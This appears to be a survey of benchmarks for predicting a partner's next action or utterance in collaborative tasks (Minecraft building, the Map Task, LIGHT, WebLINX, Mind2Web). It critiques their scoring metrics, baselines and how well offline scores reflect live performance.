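In 2024, by contrast, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that extra training on simple instructions made Nebula better at those instructions but left its F1 on human games at 39. They added only about 260 examples, whereas BAP v2 has about 37,600 synthetic items. Jayannavar and colleagues also point out that the 2024 instructions involved no dialogue and never used "left" or "right". Training on simple tasks can therefore improve the match with human Builders if it covers something the human games require. The improvement was still much smaller on the human games (about 6 points) than on random blocks (about 49).

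### When the scores miss the better answer

Jayannavar and colleagues also compared individual answers from Nebula and Llama-CRAFTS. In one item, the Architect wanted a vertical 3 × 3 red square, and four of its blocks were apparently already in place. Both models added eight blocks when only five were needed. Llama-CRAFTS built a vertical square that included all five missing blocks, for a precision of 5/8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.77. Nebula's square was horizontal, and its F1 was 0.31. Both scored 0.77 for type and colour, so the separate scores correctly show that Nebula's extra mistake was spatial.

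Another item shows that F1 alone can hide a difference between models. The Architect asked for a second line of blocks like an earlier one but in different colours. Nebula made no net change to the structure. Llama-CRAFTS built a diagonal line in the right colours but on the wrong side of the first line. Both got an F1 of zero, but Llama-CRAFTS scored 0.88 for type, colour and shape.

In a third case, the answer that Jayannavar and colleagues consider worse got the higher shape score. The Architect asked for a diagonal line of four blocks inside a ring, from top left to bottom right. Nebula placed three disconnected blocks. Llama-CRAFTS placed a straight row of four along the inside of the top edge and one more block outside the ring at the bottom right. Jayannavar and colleagues argue that Llama-CRAFTS at least partly understood that the Architect wanted a line. However, two of Nebula's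 blocks happened to fit the intended diagonal after alignment, so Nebula scored 0.57 for shape and Llama-CRAFTS only 0.22. Llama-CRAFTS had the higher overall F1, 0.22 to 0.

Sometimes the scores do not distinguish between the models' answers. When an Architect asked for two green blocks on the "other side" of a line, each model placed a row of two and got one cell right. The answers tied on every score, although Jayannavar and colleagues thought Llama-CRAFTS had better understood which side the Architect meant.

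The people who built Llama-CRAFTS made these judgements, and they rated it better in every example. Independent judges would have made the comparison more convincing. Jayannavar and colleagues considered a human evaluation but decided against it because they found it hard to write clear rules for grading a partly wrong structure. Asking judges to pick the better of two answers would not have solved the problem, since in many items neither was clearly better. The team also thought a proper study of how people should grade these answers was beyond the paper's scope.

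### Newer models and the original test

As of December 2026, Llama-CRAFTS's 2025 score of 53.0 appears to be the highest published result on the revised test. It is weak evidence about current models, because Llama-3-8B was already small when it came out in 2024.

*Does discourse structure help action prediction?* (Thompson, Chaturvedi and Asher, 2025) still used the original test, to check whether a model does better when its input includes labels showing how messages and moves relate, such as which message corrects which move. A version of Nebula with these labels scored 37 under strict F1, slightly below the original Nebula.

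Thompson and colleagues also tested Nebula on 300 short generated dialogues with answers that a program could check, partly because strict F1 penalizes valid answers to vague instructions in the human games. In each dialogue, the Architect gives three simple instructions, the Builder gets one wrong, and the Architect points out the error. Nebula made the right correction in 79% of the dialogues, and the version with labels did so in 80%. Nebula always succeeded when the mistake came in the last of the three instructions, but only 64% of the time when it came in the first. Responding to corrections is a large part of a live Builder's job, though here the model was fixing a scripted Builder's mistake rather than its own.

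*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of Minecraft building. The test consists of 723 written instructions, such as "Build a stone arch bridge", and programs check whether the result meets a set of requirements. It has no recorded partner or reference move. GPT-5 mini met all the pass-or-fail requirements on 39.6% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro on 38.3% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 26.6%. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering succeeded on about 90% of a 25-task sample.

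All three models date from 2025 and have since been replaced, and they did not see images of what they had built. The tasks also have engineering rules that the recorded games lack, including a ban on floating blocks. Even so, the pattern of errors is similar to the one in BAP v2. GPT-5 mini passed 92.7% of the checks on materials but only 53.4% of those on shape.

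## The Map Task in 2026: predicting a partner's next move and state of mind

ALMANAC, the dataset that Chen and colleagues published in 2026, uses an online version of the Map Task. Its items include the players' messages as well as their drawing, so a model has to choose between acting and speaking, which the Minecraft test never requires because it scores only block moves. The players also explained each of their 2,987 actions afterwards, whereas nobody asked the Minecraft Builders what they were thinking.

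### From paper maps to a shared screen

*The HCRC Map Task Corpus* (Anderson, Bader and colleagues, 1991) describes the original recordings of 128 conversations among 64 young adults, who took part in four each. Each person gave directions twice and followed them twice, once with a friend and once with a stranger in each role. Half of the speakers could see their partner's face. Both maps showed the starting point, but only the Instruction Giver's showed the finish. Along the route, landmarks that matched on the two maps alternated with ones that didn't, so the speakers kept running into differences they had to talk through.

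Chen and colleagues tried the original maps online, but people found the task harder on a computer and took longer, so the team used fewer landmarks and a simpler route. Fifty people then played in 25 pairs with no time limit, and sessions averaged 28 minutes. The Guide could only type messages. The Follower could type, draw, erase, undo the last edit or clear the whole drawing. In 13 randomly chosen sessions the Guide watched the Follower's drawing live, and in the other 12 saw only the original map.

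### Asking people what they were thinking

Chen and colleagues use "mental model" to mean a person's understanding of the shared goal, their partner and their own reasons for acting. They collected these mental models in two steps. When the Follower had drawn about 25%, 50% and 75% of the route, the software paused the game and asked both players what the team was trying to do, what their partner intended and what they themselves had been doing. The players answered aloud, which took 10 to 20 seconds.

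Straight after the game, each player went through their own actions one by one. For each action, they saw a screenshot and a transcript of their nearest answer from the game. They explained the action aloud and then chose labels from fixed lists:

| Label | Some of the possible answers |
|---|---|
| Team goal | Still working out the task; clear and working on it; sorting out something unclear |
| Partner intent | Partner understood; probably understood; misunderstood; gave no clear signal |
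| Own reasoning | Carrying out an agreed plan; exploring alone; checking with partner; repairing a mistake |

Despite its name, the partner-intent question is mostly about whether the partner had understood. A fourth question was whether the two players shared the same understanding.

These labels depend on memory, and people chose them after learning how the game had turned out. Chen and colleagues checked them by comparing each answer given during the game with the explanations recorded afterwards. A person's answer had an average semantic similarity of 0.43 to their own later explanations from that part of the game and 0.33 to other people's, so the explanations contain something specific to the person. But the players could see their earlier answers on screen while they recorded the explanations, which would make the two more alike even if they remembered little.

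### Items and answer keys

Each action a player takes in a test session becomes one item for that player. The model receives the map as a text grid, the history of the game and the player's answers to a questionnaire about how they work with others. In one task it predicts the next action, and in the other it predicts the labels and explanation the player gave.

Chen and colleagues put 19 sessions in the training set and six in the test set, three from each condition. Splitting by session keeps a model from training on other parts of a test conversation. They chose the test sessions to resemble the training sessions as closely as possible, by minimising

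L = Σ<sub>d</sub> |μ<sub>d</sub><sup>train</sup> − μ<sub>d</sub><sup>test</sup>| + Σ<sub>d</sub> |σ<sub>d</sub><sup>train</sup> − σ<sub>d</sub><sup>test</sup>|

Here d runs over the action types and mental-model labels, μ is the average share of a session that each one takes up, and σ is how much that share varies between sessions. This avoids an unusual test set, but it also makes the test pairs more typical than a random new pair would be. The paper shows only one pair of maps. If every session used it, ALMANAC's training sessions include people drawing the same route that the model is tested on, whereas the Minecraft test uses structures absent from the training games.

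The benchmark applies two different standards to the next action:

| Prediction | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Type of action | What the person did |
| Message | What the person wrote |
| Drawing | The correct route |

Each cell the model draws scores max(0, 1 − d/3), where d is the distance to the nearest cell of the correct route, counting a diagonal step as one. A cell on the route scores 1, a neighbouring cell 2/3, and a cell three or more steps away 0. The drawing score is the average over all the cells the model drew.

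Suppose the route runs down column 8 of the grid and the human Follower mistakenly draws four cells down column 7. A model that predicts exactly those four cells scores 0.67, and a model that draws down column 8 scores 1. Yet under the prompt's instructions, the model should predict the human's mistake. Its goal is not to solve the task perfectly, and it should predict the best action only if this particular person would probably take it. A model that follows these instructions loses points for its drawing, while one that tries to play well instead loses points for choosing a different type of action from the human.

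The drawing score also has no penalty for what a model leaves out, so a model that drew only the starting cell, which it can read off the map data, would score 1. And one landmark is in the wrong place on the Follower's map, so a Follower who does exactly what the Guide says near that landmark may leave the correct route.

### A perfect score for the Guide

Every model scored 1.00 for predicting the Guide's type of action, in both conditions. The Guide can only send messages, and the prompt lists "message" as the only option, so a program that always printed that word would also score 1.00. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a model can guide anyone. The meaningful measure is the similarity between the model's predicted message and the human's, which was between 0.20 and 0.33.

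The Follower chooses from five types of action. In the table, the first number in each cell is for sessions where the Guide could see the drawing, and the second is for sessions where the Guide could not. All the scores are from 2026, though newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

| Model | Type of action (accuracy) | Message (similarity) | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.55 / 0.43 |
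| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.57 / 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.26 | 0.54 / 0.55 |

Chen and colleagues don't give a baseline for always guessing the most common action, or say how many of the messages came from Followers, so the baseline can only be estimated roughly. The test sessions average about 74 messages, 25 drawing actions, 17 erasures and 8 undos. If Followers sent between a quarter and a half of the messages, always guessing the most common action would be right 36–45% of the time when the Guide could see the drawing, and 32–39% when the Guide could not. GPT-5.5 is clearly above these figures, but Llama 3.3's 0.44 in the visible condition may be no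 better than always guessing the same action.

The recall results support a similar conclusion. Recall values differ from the accuracy values, so Chen and colleagues presumably averaged recall over the types of action. Always guessing the same type would then score 0.20 if all five types occur. GPT-5.5 scored 0.44 with the drawing visible and 0.35 with it hidden, and the other models scored between 0.27 and 0.37. The models evidently missed many of the less common actions.

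Some of the Followers' actions would be hard for anyone to predict. In the test sessions, Followers erased, undid or cleared about as often as they drew. To match a correction, the model has to predict when a Follower will notice their own mistake, which the model might not have made. A Follower who drew the segment correctly would have nothing to erase.

The four models that had no training on ALMANAC predicted the type of action better when the Guide could not see the drawing. Chen and colleagues suggest that a Guide who can see it interrupts and corrects more, which makes the next move harder to infer from text. The prompts may also contribute, since they include a statement that the players cannot see each other's maps, and the paper includes no separate version for sessions when the Guide could see the drawing.

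The humans' finished drawings averaged 0.66 for accuracy, with 0.65 when the Guide could see and 0.67 when the Guide could not. The models' drawing scores are lower, but the two can't be compared directly, because people had a whole session to fix their mistakes and a model gets one action. Imitating people is different from being correct in this test, since the average person would fall well short of full marks if everything were scored against the correct route.

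### Small models trained on the sessions

The two fine-tuned models learned from just 19 sessions. Qwen3-4B tied with GPT-5.5 at predicting the type of action when the drawing was visible and was five points behind when it was hidden. The larger Qwen3-30B was slightly worse on this measure but better at drawing. In the visible sessions, both wrote Follower messages closer to the human's than GPT-5.5 did. In the hidden sessions, their messages scored 0.23 and 0.26, below all four models that weren't fine-tuned.

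Chen and colleagues conclude that training on ALMANAC can close the gap with larger models. This looks right for the type of action, but the training specifically teaches models to predict a Follower's habits. If all the sessions use the same map, the 30B model's steady drawing scores could also come partly from having learned the route.

### Does it help to know what the person was thinking?

Chen and colleagues also gave four models the person's own mental-model annotations before asking for the next action. Accuracy in predicting the Follower's type of action rose by one to seven points, except for Llama 3.3 in the hidden condition, where it stayed at 0.51. GPT-5.5 reached 0.58 and 0.61. Drawing scores rose in some cases and fell in others. Llama 3.3's score fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the Guide could see and rose from 0.45 to 0.56 when the Guide could not.

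With the annotations, most message scores rose by about two points, but GPT-5.5's similarity to the Follower's message fell from 0.32 to 0.17 in the visible condition. In the hidden condition, it rose from 0.36 to 0.38. The paper's discussion says the annotations raised the score from 0.17 to 0.38, but those scores come from different conditions and both include the annotations. The 0.17 in the visible condition may also be an error, since the model's word-overlap score there is the same.

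In another setting, the model first guessed the person's mental model and then used that guess. In the visible condition, Claude 4.6 Sonnet's accuracy on the Follower's type of action rose from 0.47 to 0.60 with its own guess, but only to 0.51 with the real annotations. For the Guide's messages in the same condition, GPT-5.5 improved from 0.24 to 0.31 with its own guess and to 0.25 with the Guide's actual account. The extra step of reasoning, or the form in which the model put its guess, may matter more than accurate information about the person, since otherwise the real annotations should have worked better.

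### Predicting the labels themselves

In the second task, the models label the mental model directly. The table shows how often they chose the same label as the player, again with the visible condition first.

| Model | Role | Team goal | Partner intent | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Follower | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | Guide | 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.29 / 0.32 |
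| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Follower | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.55 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Guide | 0.48 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.27 / 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | Follower | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | Guide | 0.37 / 0.51 | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.28 / 0.30 |

The Guide's actions are trivial to classify, but the Guide's thinking is much harder to predict than the Follower's. Chen and colleagues think this is because the Guide plans and monitors privately, while the Follower's thinking stays close to the instructions. Own reasoning was the hardest label to predict in nearly every case, probably because people seldom typed their reasons into the chat. It also has more possible answers than the other two labels.

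The 4B model's high scores for the Follower may partly reflect copying. The input for this task includes the player's earlier mental-model annotations, so a model could score well by repeating the last label whenever people kept the same one for several actions. The model's explanations are also consistent with copying. In the visible condition, they scored 0.68 against the Follower's own on a measure of shared word sequences, while no untrained model exceeded 0.25. People may have explained a run of similar strokes in similar words, and the model could have learned to copy the previous explanation. A baseline that repeated the last label would show how much of the label score could come from repetition.

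*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) compared people's and language models' accounts of what team members believed in six recorded dialogues. The models gave accounts that looked coherent in simple cases, but made systematic errors when the answer required spatial reasoning, which the Map Task depends on most.

### Six test sessions

Each score for the Follower in one condition is based on three people, who probably took between 210 and 270 actions in total in the visible condition. If those actions were independent, a score of 0.56 on 250 items would have a 95% margin of error of about six points either way. The real margin is probably wider because actions within a session are not independent. Comparing two models on the same items is more precise, but gains of one or two points are still weak evidence that adding a mental model helps. Chen and colleagues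 also don't report how well another person could predict the same moves, so it is unclear how far above 0.6 any model could score.

They acknowledge that the dataset is small, covers one task and relies partly on recall. They use action prediction only as a diagnostic, and their goal is an agent that keeps an accurate mental model throughout a task. They also note that a system that predicts behaviour well may not predict thoughts well.

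### Models playing the Map Task with each other

An overlapping team also tested some of these models in live games. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, had two copies of the same model play Guide and Follower, for up to 120 steps. These are the accuracy scores for the finished routes, with the human pairs from ALMANAC for comparison:

| Pair | Guide cannot see the drawing | Guide sees the drawing |
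|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Humans (ALMANAC) | 0.67 | 0.65 |

When the Guide could see the drawing, GPT-5.5 predicted the human Follower's type of action only 56% of the time. In the same condition, two copies of the model reproduced almost the whole route in 33 messages, compared with an average of about 74 in the human sessions. Corrections made up 36% of the GPT-5.5 Follower's drawing actions when the Guide could see the drawing, and none when the Guide could not. The model apparently used the feedback well, but differently from the human Followers, and a test that rewards matching a human's next move gives no credit for that.

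Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Qwen3.6-35B are an even clearer case. In ALMANAC, they scored within two points of each other on the Follower's type of action and on drawing, in both conditions. When each model played live with a copy of itself and the drawing was visible, Claude's pair scored 0.61 and Qwen's 0.23. With a longer prompt that explained theories of collaboration, the scores were 0.71 and 0.56. *CollabSim* doesn't report how much these results vary between games, and the routes may not have been scored in exactly the same way as the humans'. A model's copy may also share its habits of description in a way that a human partner would not.

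## Predicting what to say as well as what to do

In ALMANAC, every model's messages scored below 0.4 for similarity to what the person wrote. A low score could mean that the models said the wrong thing, or that they said something sensible in different words. Older tests that used utterances as reference moves had the same problem, and some researchers checked the scores against human judgement.

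### Writing the Architect's next message

Narayan-Chen and colleagues first used their Minecraft games to test models in the Architect's role. Each item is a point in a game where the human Architect sent a message, and the model must write its own message for that point. It can use the conversation so far, the current structure and the target. The test set has 2,855 items.

The team trained two recurrent networks in 2019. The basic one took only the dialogue as input. The fuller one also took counts of how many blocks of each colour the Builder still had to place or remove, both overall and around the latest move. The program averaged these counts over the alignments that left the fewest differences between the copy and the target.

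To score the messages, they used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference text:

BLEU-N = b × (P<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>2</sub> × … × P<sub>N</sub>)<sup>1/N</sup>

P<sub>1</sub> is the share of the model's words that also appear in the human's message, P<sub>2</sub> is the share of its word pairs, and so on. The factor b lowers the score of messages that are shorter than the human's. Suppose the last block was red and the human Architect wrote "put a red block on top":

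| Model's message | Words shared | Pairs shared | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| place a red block on top | 5/6 | 4/5 | 0.82 |
| put a blue block on top | 5/6 | 3/5 | 0.71 |
| same colour again, one higher | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |

A Builder would do the right thing after the first and third messages, but the second scores far above the third.

Narayan-Chen and colleagues also asked three people who had played the game to judge messages in 100 test situations. The raters saw the two models' messages and the human's in random order. BLEU and the colour scores in this table are multiplied by 100:

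| Source of message | BLEU-4 | Colour words (precision / recall) | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, dialogue only | 2.8 | 8.1 / 17.0 | 14% | 28% | 48% |
| Network with block counts | 2.9 | 14.9 / 28.7 | 25% | 36% | 32% |
| Human Architect | – | – | 89% | 2% | 0% |

The remaining messages did not contain enough information to judge. Adding block counts barely changed BLEU-4, although the raters found more correct messages. The scores for colour words did improve, probably because the colour of the next block matters more to the Builder than the rest of the wording.

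The raters also labelled the purpose of each message. Humans gave an instruction in 47% of their messages, compared with 72% for the better model. They corrected or clarified something in 23% of their messages, compared with 3% for each model. A live Architect that behaved like these models would keep giving instructions while the Builder's mistakes accumulated.

No Builder acted on the models' messages in this study. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (2021) describes a later contest whose organisers planned to pair each submitted Architect with three human builders, who would each build three structures from its instructions.

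### Word overlap and human ratings

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared BLEU and similar scores with human ratings of replies. The study used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical support chat, with five replies to each: one picked at random, three from models and one written by a person. Volunteers from a computer science department rated how reasonable each reply was, from 1 to 5.

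The rank correlation between BLEU-2 and the ratings was 0.36 for the Twitter replies and 0.04 for the technical chat, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. When the researchers split the raters into two random groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95 in both domains. People therefore largely agreed on which replies were good, but BLEU did not reflect their judgement.

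Embeddings are meant to handle differences in wording. They represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. One method averages the lists for all the words in a model's reply and compares that average with the one for the human's reply. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.23 on Twitter and −0.14 on the technical chat. In one conversation, a person said they were sad and a model replied "i'm just so happy for you". The embedding scores for this reply were high, but the raters disliked it.

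Better embeddings would solve only part of the problem. In another example from Liu and colleagues, one person suggests seeing a film. The recorded reply declines, while the model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both are good replies, but they mean opposite things, so they should differ even under a perfect measure of meaning.

Liu and colleagues suggest that word overlap may work better where there are fewer sensible things to say. Instructions in Minecraft are more limited than chat on Twitter, yet BLEU-4 scores still failed to reflect most of the difference that the raters saw between the two Architects.

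### Choosing a reply from a list

A multiple-choice test avoids comparing wordings. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, collected about 930,000 two-person conversations from chat rooms where users of the Ubuntu operating system help each other. For each test item, they cut a conversation off just before a message and mixed that message with others drawn at random from elsewhere in the test set. The model ranks the messages by how well they fit the conversation.

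The usual score is recall at k, the share of items in which the real reply is among the model's top k choices. With n options, random guessing gives k/n. The 2015 results were as follows:

| Wrong replies | Score | Guessing | Word matching | LSTM network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recall at 1 | 50% | 65.9% | 87.8% |
| 9 | Recall at 1 | 10% | 41.0% | 60.4% |
| 9 | Recall at 2 | 20% | 54.5% | 74.5% |
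| 9 | Recall at 5 | 50% | 70.8% | 92.6% |

The LSTM is a recurrent network designed to retain information over long inputs. Its recall score ranges from 60.4% to 92.6% depending on the list length and k, so a recall score is hard to interpret unless both are reported.

Word matching picks the reply that shares the most distinctive words with the conversation. It scores 41% when the real reply is listed with nine wrong ones, because wrong replies chosen at random are usually about something else. In one item, a user asks about moving some drives. The real reply mentions an enclosure and copying by USB, while the wrong one explains how to stop a running program. Choosing correctly only requires identifying which reply is about storage, not whether the advice makes sense.

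Lowe and colleagues proposed drawing wrong replies that resemble the real one, which would require a finer understanding of the conversation. But a similar reply is also more likely to be a good one. Even a random draw can produce a reply such as "thanks, I'll try that", which fits many conversations but still counts as wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each wrong option has a probability q of being as good as the real reply, and a perfect judge picks at random among the good ones. With n options, the judge's expected recall at 1 is

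(1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>) / (nq)

If q is 5%, the judge scores 80% on a list of ten and 64% on a list of twenty. Longer lists therefore make an item harder partly by adding correct answers that are missing from the key.

Some evaluations still choose wrong replies at random. *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025), for example, uses the Ubuntu corpus with one, two or five of them.

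### How people score

Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, gave such items to people. Each had one real reply and four random ones, so guessing would score 20%. The researchers recruited 145 paid workers online and eight volunteers from their own computer science department who knew Ubuntu. These are the figures for recall at 1:

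| Who chose | Film dialogue | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 65.9% | 74.1% | 52.9% |
| Department volunteers | 69.7% | 88.4% | 83.8% |
| 2015 LSTM network | 50.6% | 66.9% | 66.2% |

The Ubuntu figure for online workers leaves out ten who said they knew the system well, but those ten scored no better, at 52.0%. Because there were only eight volunteers, their Ubuntu score has a margin of error of about eight points.

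The volunteers picked the real Ubuntu reply 83.8% of the time, which suggests that most of the wrong replies were worse than the real one, at least to someone who understood the subject. For film dialogue, even the volunteers missed three items in ten. Lowe and colleagues think this is because film lines are often short and generic, and make less sense without the picture and plot.

On Ubuntu, the network scored 13 points higher than the online workers but 18 points lower than the volunteers, so the comparison depends heavily on who the people are. Because the network could only rank replies that somebody else had written, its lead over the workers doesn't show that it could have helped a user.

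### Speech, actions and emotes in LIGHT

*Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (Urbanek, Fan and colleagues, 2019) applied multiple choice to actions as well as speech. Its game, LIGHT, describes a fantasy world entirely in text. Two online workers play characters in the same place, such as a king and a servant in a castle foyer. On each turn, a player writes a line of dialogue and can also perform an action or an emote, such as a wave or a frown. The researchers recorded 10,777 of these scenes.

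Characters give each other orders, although the players are not formally assigned the roles of instruction giver and instruction follower. In one scene, the king hands the servant his sceptre and tells him to polish it. The servant agrees and puts the sceptre in a small bucket.

The test has separate items for dialogue, actions and emotes, so the model always knows which type of move to predict. For dialogue, it ranks the real line against 19 random ones. For actions, it chooses among those possible in the game at that moment, and for emotes among all 22. The table gives accuracy in locations that also appeared in the training data:

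| Who chose | Dialogue | Action | Emote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 12.2% | 4.5% |
| BERT Bi-Ranker (2019) | 76.5% | 42.5% | 25.0% |
| BERT Cross-Ranker (2019) | 74.9% | 50.7% | 25.8% |
| People | 87.5% | 62.0% | 27.0% |

Both models use BERT, a language model from 2018. The Bi-Ranker encodes the scene and each option separately, while the Cross-Ranker encodes them together. The human scores come from a smaller set of items. Urbanek and colleagues kept only people who had done well on practice items, so a typical person would probably score lower.

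People did much better on dialogue than on actions, although guessing is harder with 20 lines to choose from. The wrong lines come from other scenes and often don't fit, while the wrong actions are all possible in the current scene and several may be reasonable for the character. For example, the servant could have started polishing the sceptre, kept hold of it or handed it back.

LIGHT includes a human comparison, which the Minecraft and ALMANAC tests lack. Selected people matched the recorded action 62% of the time, so a model's 50.7% is closer to human level than it first appears. On emotes, the Cross-Ranker scored only 1.2 points below people, but people themselves were wrong almost three times in four, so the small gap mainly reflects how hard emotes are to predict.

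LIGHT also provides evidence that speech and action should be studied together. On the validation set, a Bi-Ranker given only earlier actions and emotes predicted the next action correctly 18.3% of the time. Adding the dialogue raised this to 40.7%.

### WebLINX: clicking, typing or talking

In WebLINX, as in ALMANAC, the model has to decide whether to speak or act, whereas LIGHT tells it which to do. For *WebLINX*, Lù, Kasner and Reddy (2024) hired eight trained annotators to work in pairs. In each pair, an instructor asked for things to be done on the web, and a navigator operated the browser and replied in a chat window. The instructor could usually see the navigator's screen. The pairs produced 2,337 sessions, averaging 43 turns each, on 155 real websites.

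Every turn by the navigator can become an item. The model receives the page's code and a screenshot where available, the instructor's latest message, and the last five actions and five messages. It must produce one move, usually one of these five:

- click on an element of the page
- type text into an element
- submit a form
- load a web address
- say something to the instructor

Lù and colleagues don't measure whether the model completes a whole task, because the instructor reveals and changes the goal as the conversation goes on. They score each turn using up to three measures. Intent match is 1 if the model chose the same type of move as the human and 0 otherwise. Element overlap compares the areas of the two chosen page elements on the screen:

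IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

The measure of text similarity is chrF, an F1 score on short sequences of characters. A version for web addresses compares segments of the address.

A turn with the wrong intent scores zero. Otherwise, a click or form submission scores its IoU, a message or web address scores its text similarity, and typed text scores the product of the two. The overall score is the average over all turns.

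### One item worked through

In one recorded session, the instructor wants an email with the subject "Invitation to Collaboration". The reference move is to type those words into the subject field. Suppose this field measures 400 by 40 pixels and sits inside a row of 400 by 80. Some possible answers would score as follows:

| Model's move | Intent | IoU | Text | Turn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
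| Types the subject in the field | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Types the subject, but selects the whole row | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Types the recipient's name in the field | 1 | 1 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Clicks on the field before typing | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Asks who should receive the email | 0 | – | – | 0 |

GPT-4V, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gave a recipient's name instead of the subject. That was a mistake, so its low score is fair. Many people would click on the field first, but that action scores even lower. The question in the last row might also be reasonable if the instructor hadn't named anyone. Lù and colleagues criticise a different model for not asking it when told to write an email.

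Messages are also hard to score. When an instructor asked the navigator to like and bookmark a listing, the human navigator replied "Alright". A fine-tuned Llama-2 predicted the same reply and would score 1. GPT-4V generated a message that acknowledged the request and offered further help, which shares almost no character sequences with "Alright". A model that clicked the bookmark button without replying would score 0 on this turn, even though it would have done part of what the instructor asked.

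In another item, the instructor asked for a link and the human again answered "Alright." Llama-2 generated "Okay." and GPT-4V generated an incorrect link. Both replies would score close to zero because neither resembles the human's, but only GPT-4V's would mislead the instructor.

### WebLINX scores

The table gives scores from 2024, multiplied by 100. The first four score columns cover conditions that differ from the training data, such as new websites, and the last covers familiar conditions.

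| Model | Intent | Element | Text | Overall | Overall, familiar sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, prompted | 43.7 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4V, prompted | 42.4 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 41.7 | 10.9 | 6.8 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 77.6 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 21.2 | 30.8 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, fine-tuned | 84.0 | 22.6 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 37.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 83.0 | 22.8 | 26.6 | 25.2 | 37.0 |

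Fine-tuned models usually chose the right type of move but often got the element or the wording wrong. Training on the recordings nearly doubled Llama-2's intent score and raised its overall score from 5.2 to 25.2. The fine-tuned Llama-2 also beat GPT-4V, which is a much more capable model in general.

Some of this gain reflects better navigation. In two of the paper's examples, Llama-2 clicked correctly where GPT-4V chose the wrong news item or tried to open a window that was already open. But Lù and colleagues also observed that Llama-2 had learned the annotators' writing style. Only eight annotators produced all the sessions, so a model can score higher by learning when they tended to say "Alright", which would be of little use to a new instructor.

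The models are several generations old. Lù and colleagues also acknowledge that, as is usual in offline tests, static demonstrations cannot show how an agent would do if it took a different path.

### From recorded steps to live websites

Researchers have tested some of the same web agents on both recordings and live sites, using tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of more than 2,000 recorded web tasks. Each task gives the agent one written request, such as renting a truck at the lowest rate, with no dialogue afterward. The results therefore reflect the effect of leaving the recorded path, but not the effect of a person responding to the agent.

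Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested SeeAct, an agent that used GPT-4V to describe each step in words. In one version, human annotators found the button or field described. The researchers counted a step on the recordings as successful only if both the element and the operation matched the human's. On live sites, they measured whether the agent completed the task.

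| Model | Recorded steps: new tasks | Recorded steps: new sites | Recorded steps: new domains | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with human help | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% | 51.1% |
| FLAN-T5, fine-tuned on the recordings | 53.5% | 41.1% | 38.9% | 8.9% |

The two systems were only 8.4 points apart on recorded steps for new tasks on familiar sites, but on live sites GPT-4V completed nearly six times as many tasks as the other system. Part of its lead comes from the human help, but it had that help in both tests. GPT-4V ranked higher in both, but the offline scores greatly understated the difference.

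The 51.1% is surprisingly high given the step scores. If a task takes seven steps and each has an independent 62% chance of matching the recording, all seven will match only about 3.5% of the time. Errors are not independent, since some tasks are harder than others, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Many of GPT-4V's mismatches must have been harmless or recoverable. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks that can be completed in several ways, and consider the live results a better measure of true performance.

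Websites also change after the recording. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, examined 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference steps. They built Online-Mind2Web, a live test with 300 tasks on 136 sites, and had at least two people judge each attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and four other agents, including SeeAct, completed between 28% and 31%.

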